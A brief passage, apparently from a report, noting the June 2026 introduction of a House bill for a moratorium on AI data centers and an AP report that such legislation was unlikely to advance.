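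Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 24 June with nine cosponsors and the same export clause. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) said in March that the legislation was unlikely to advance in either chamber.
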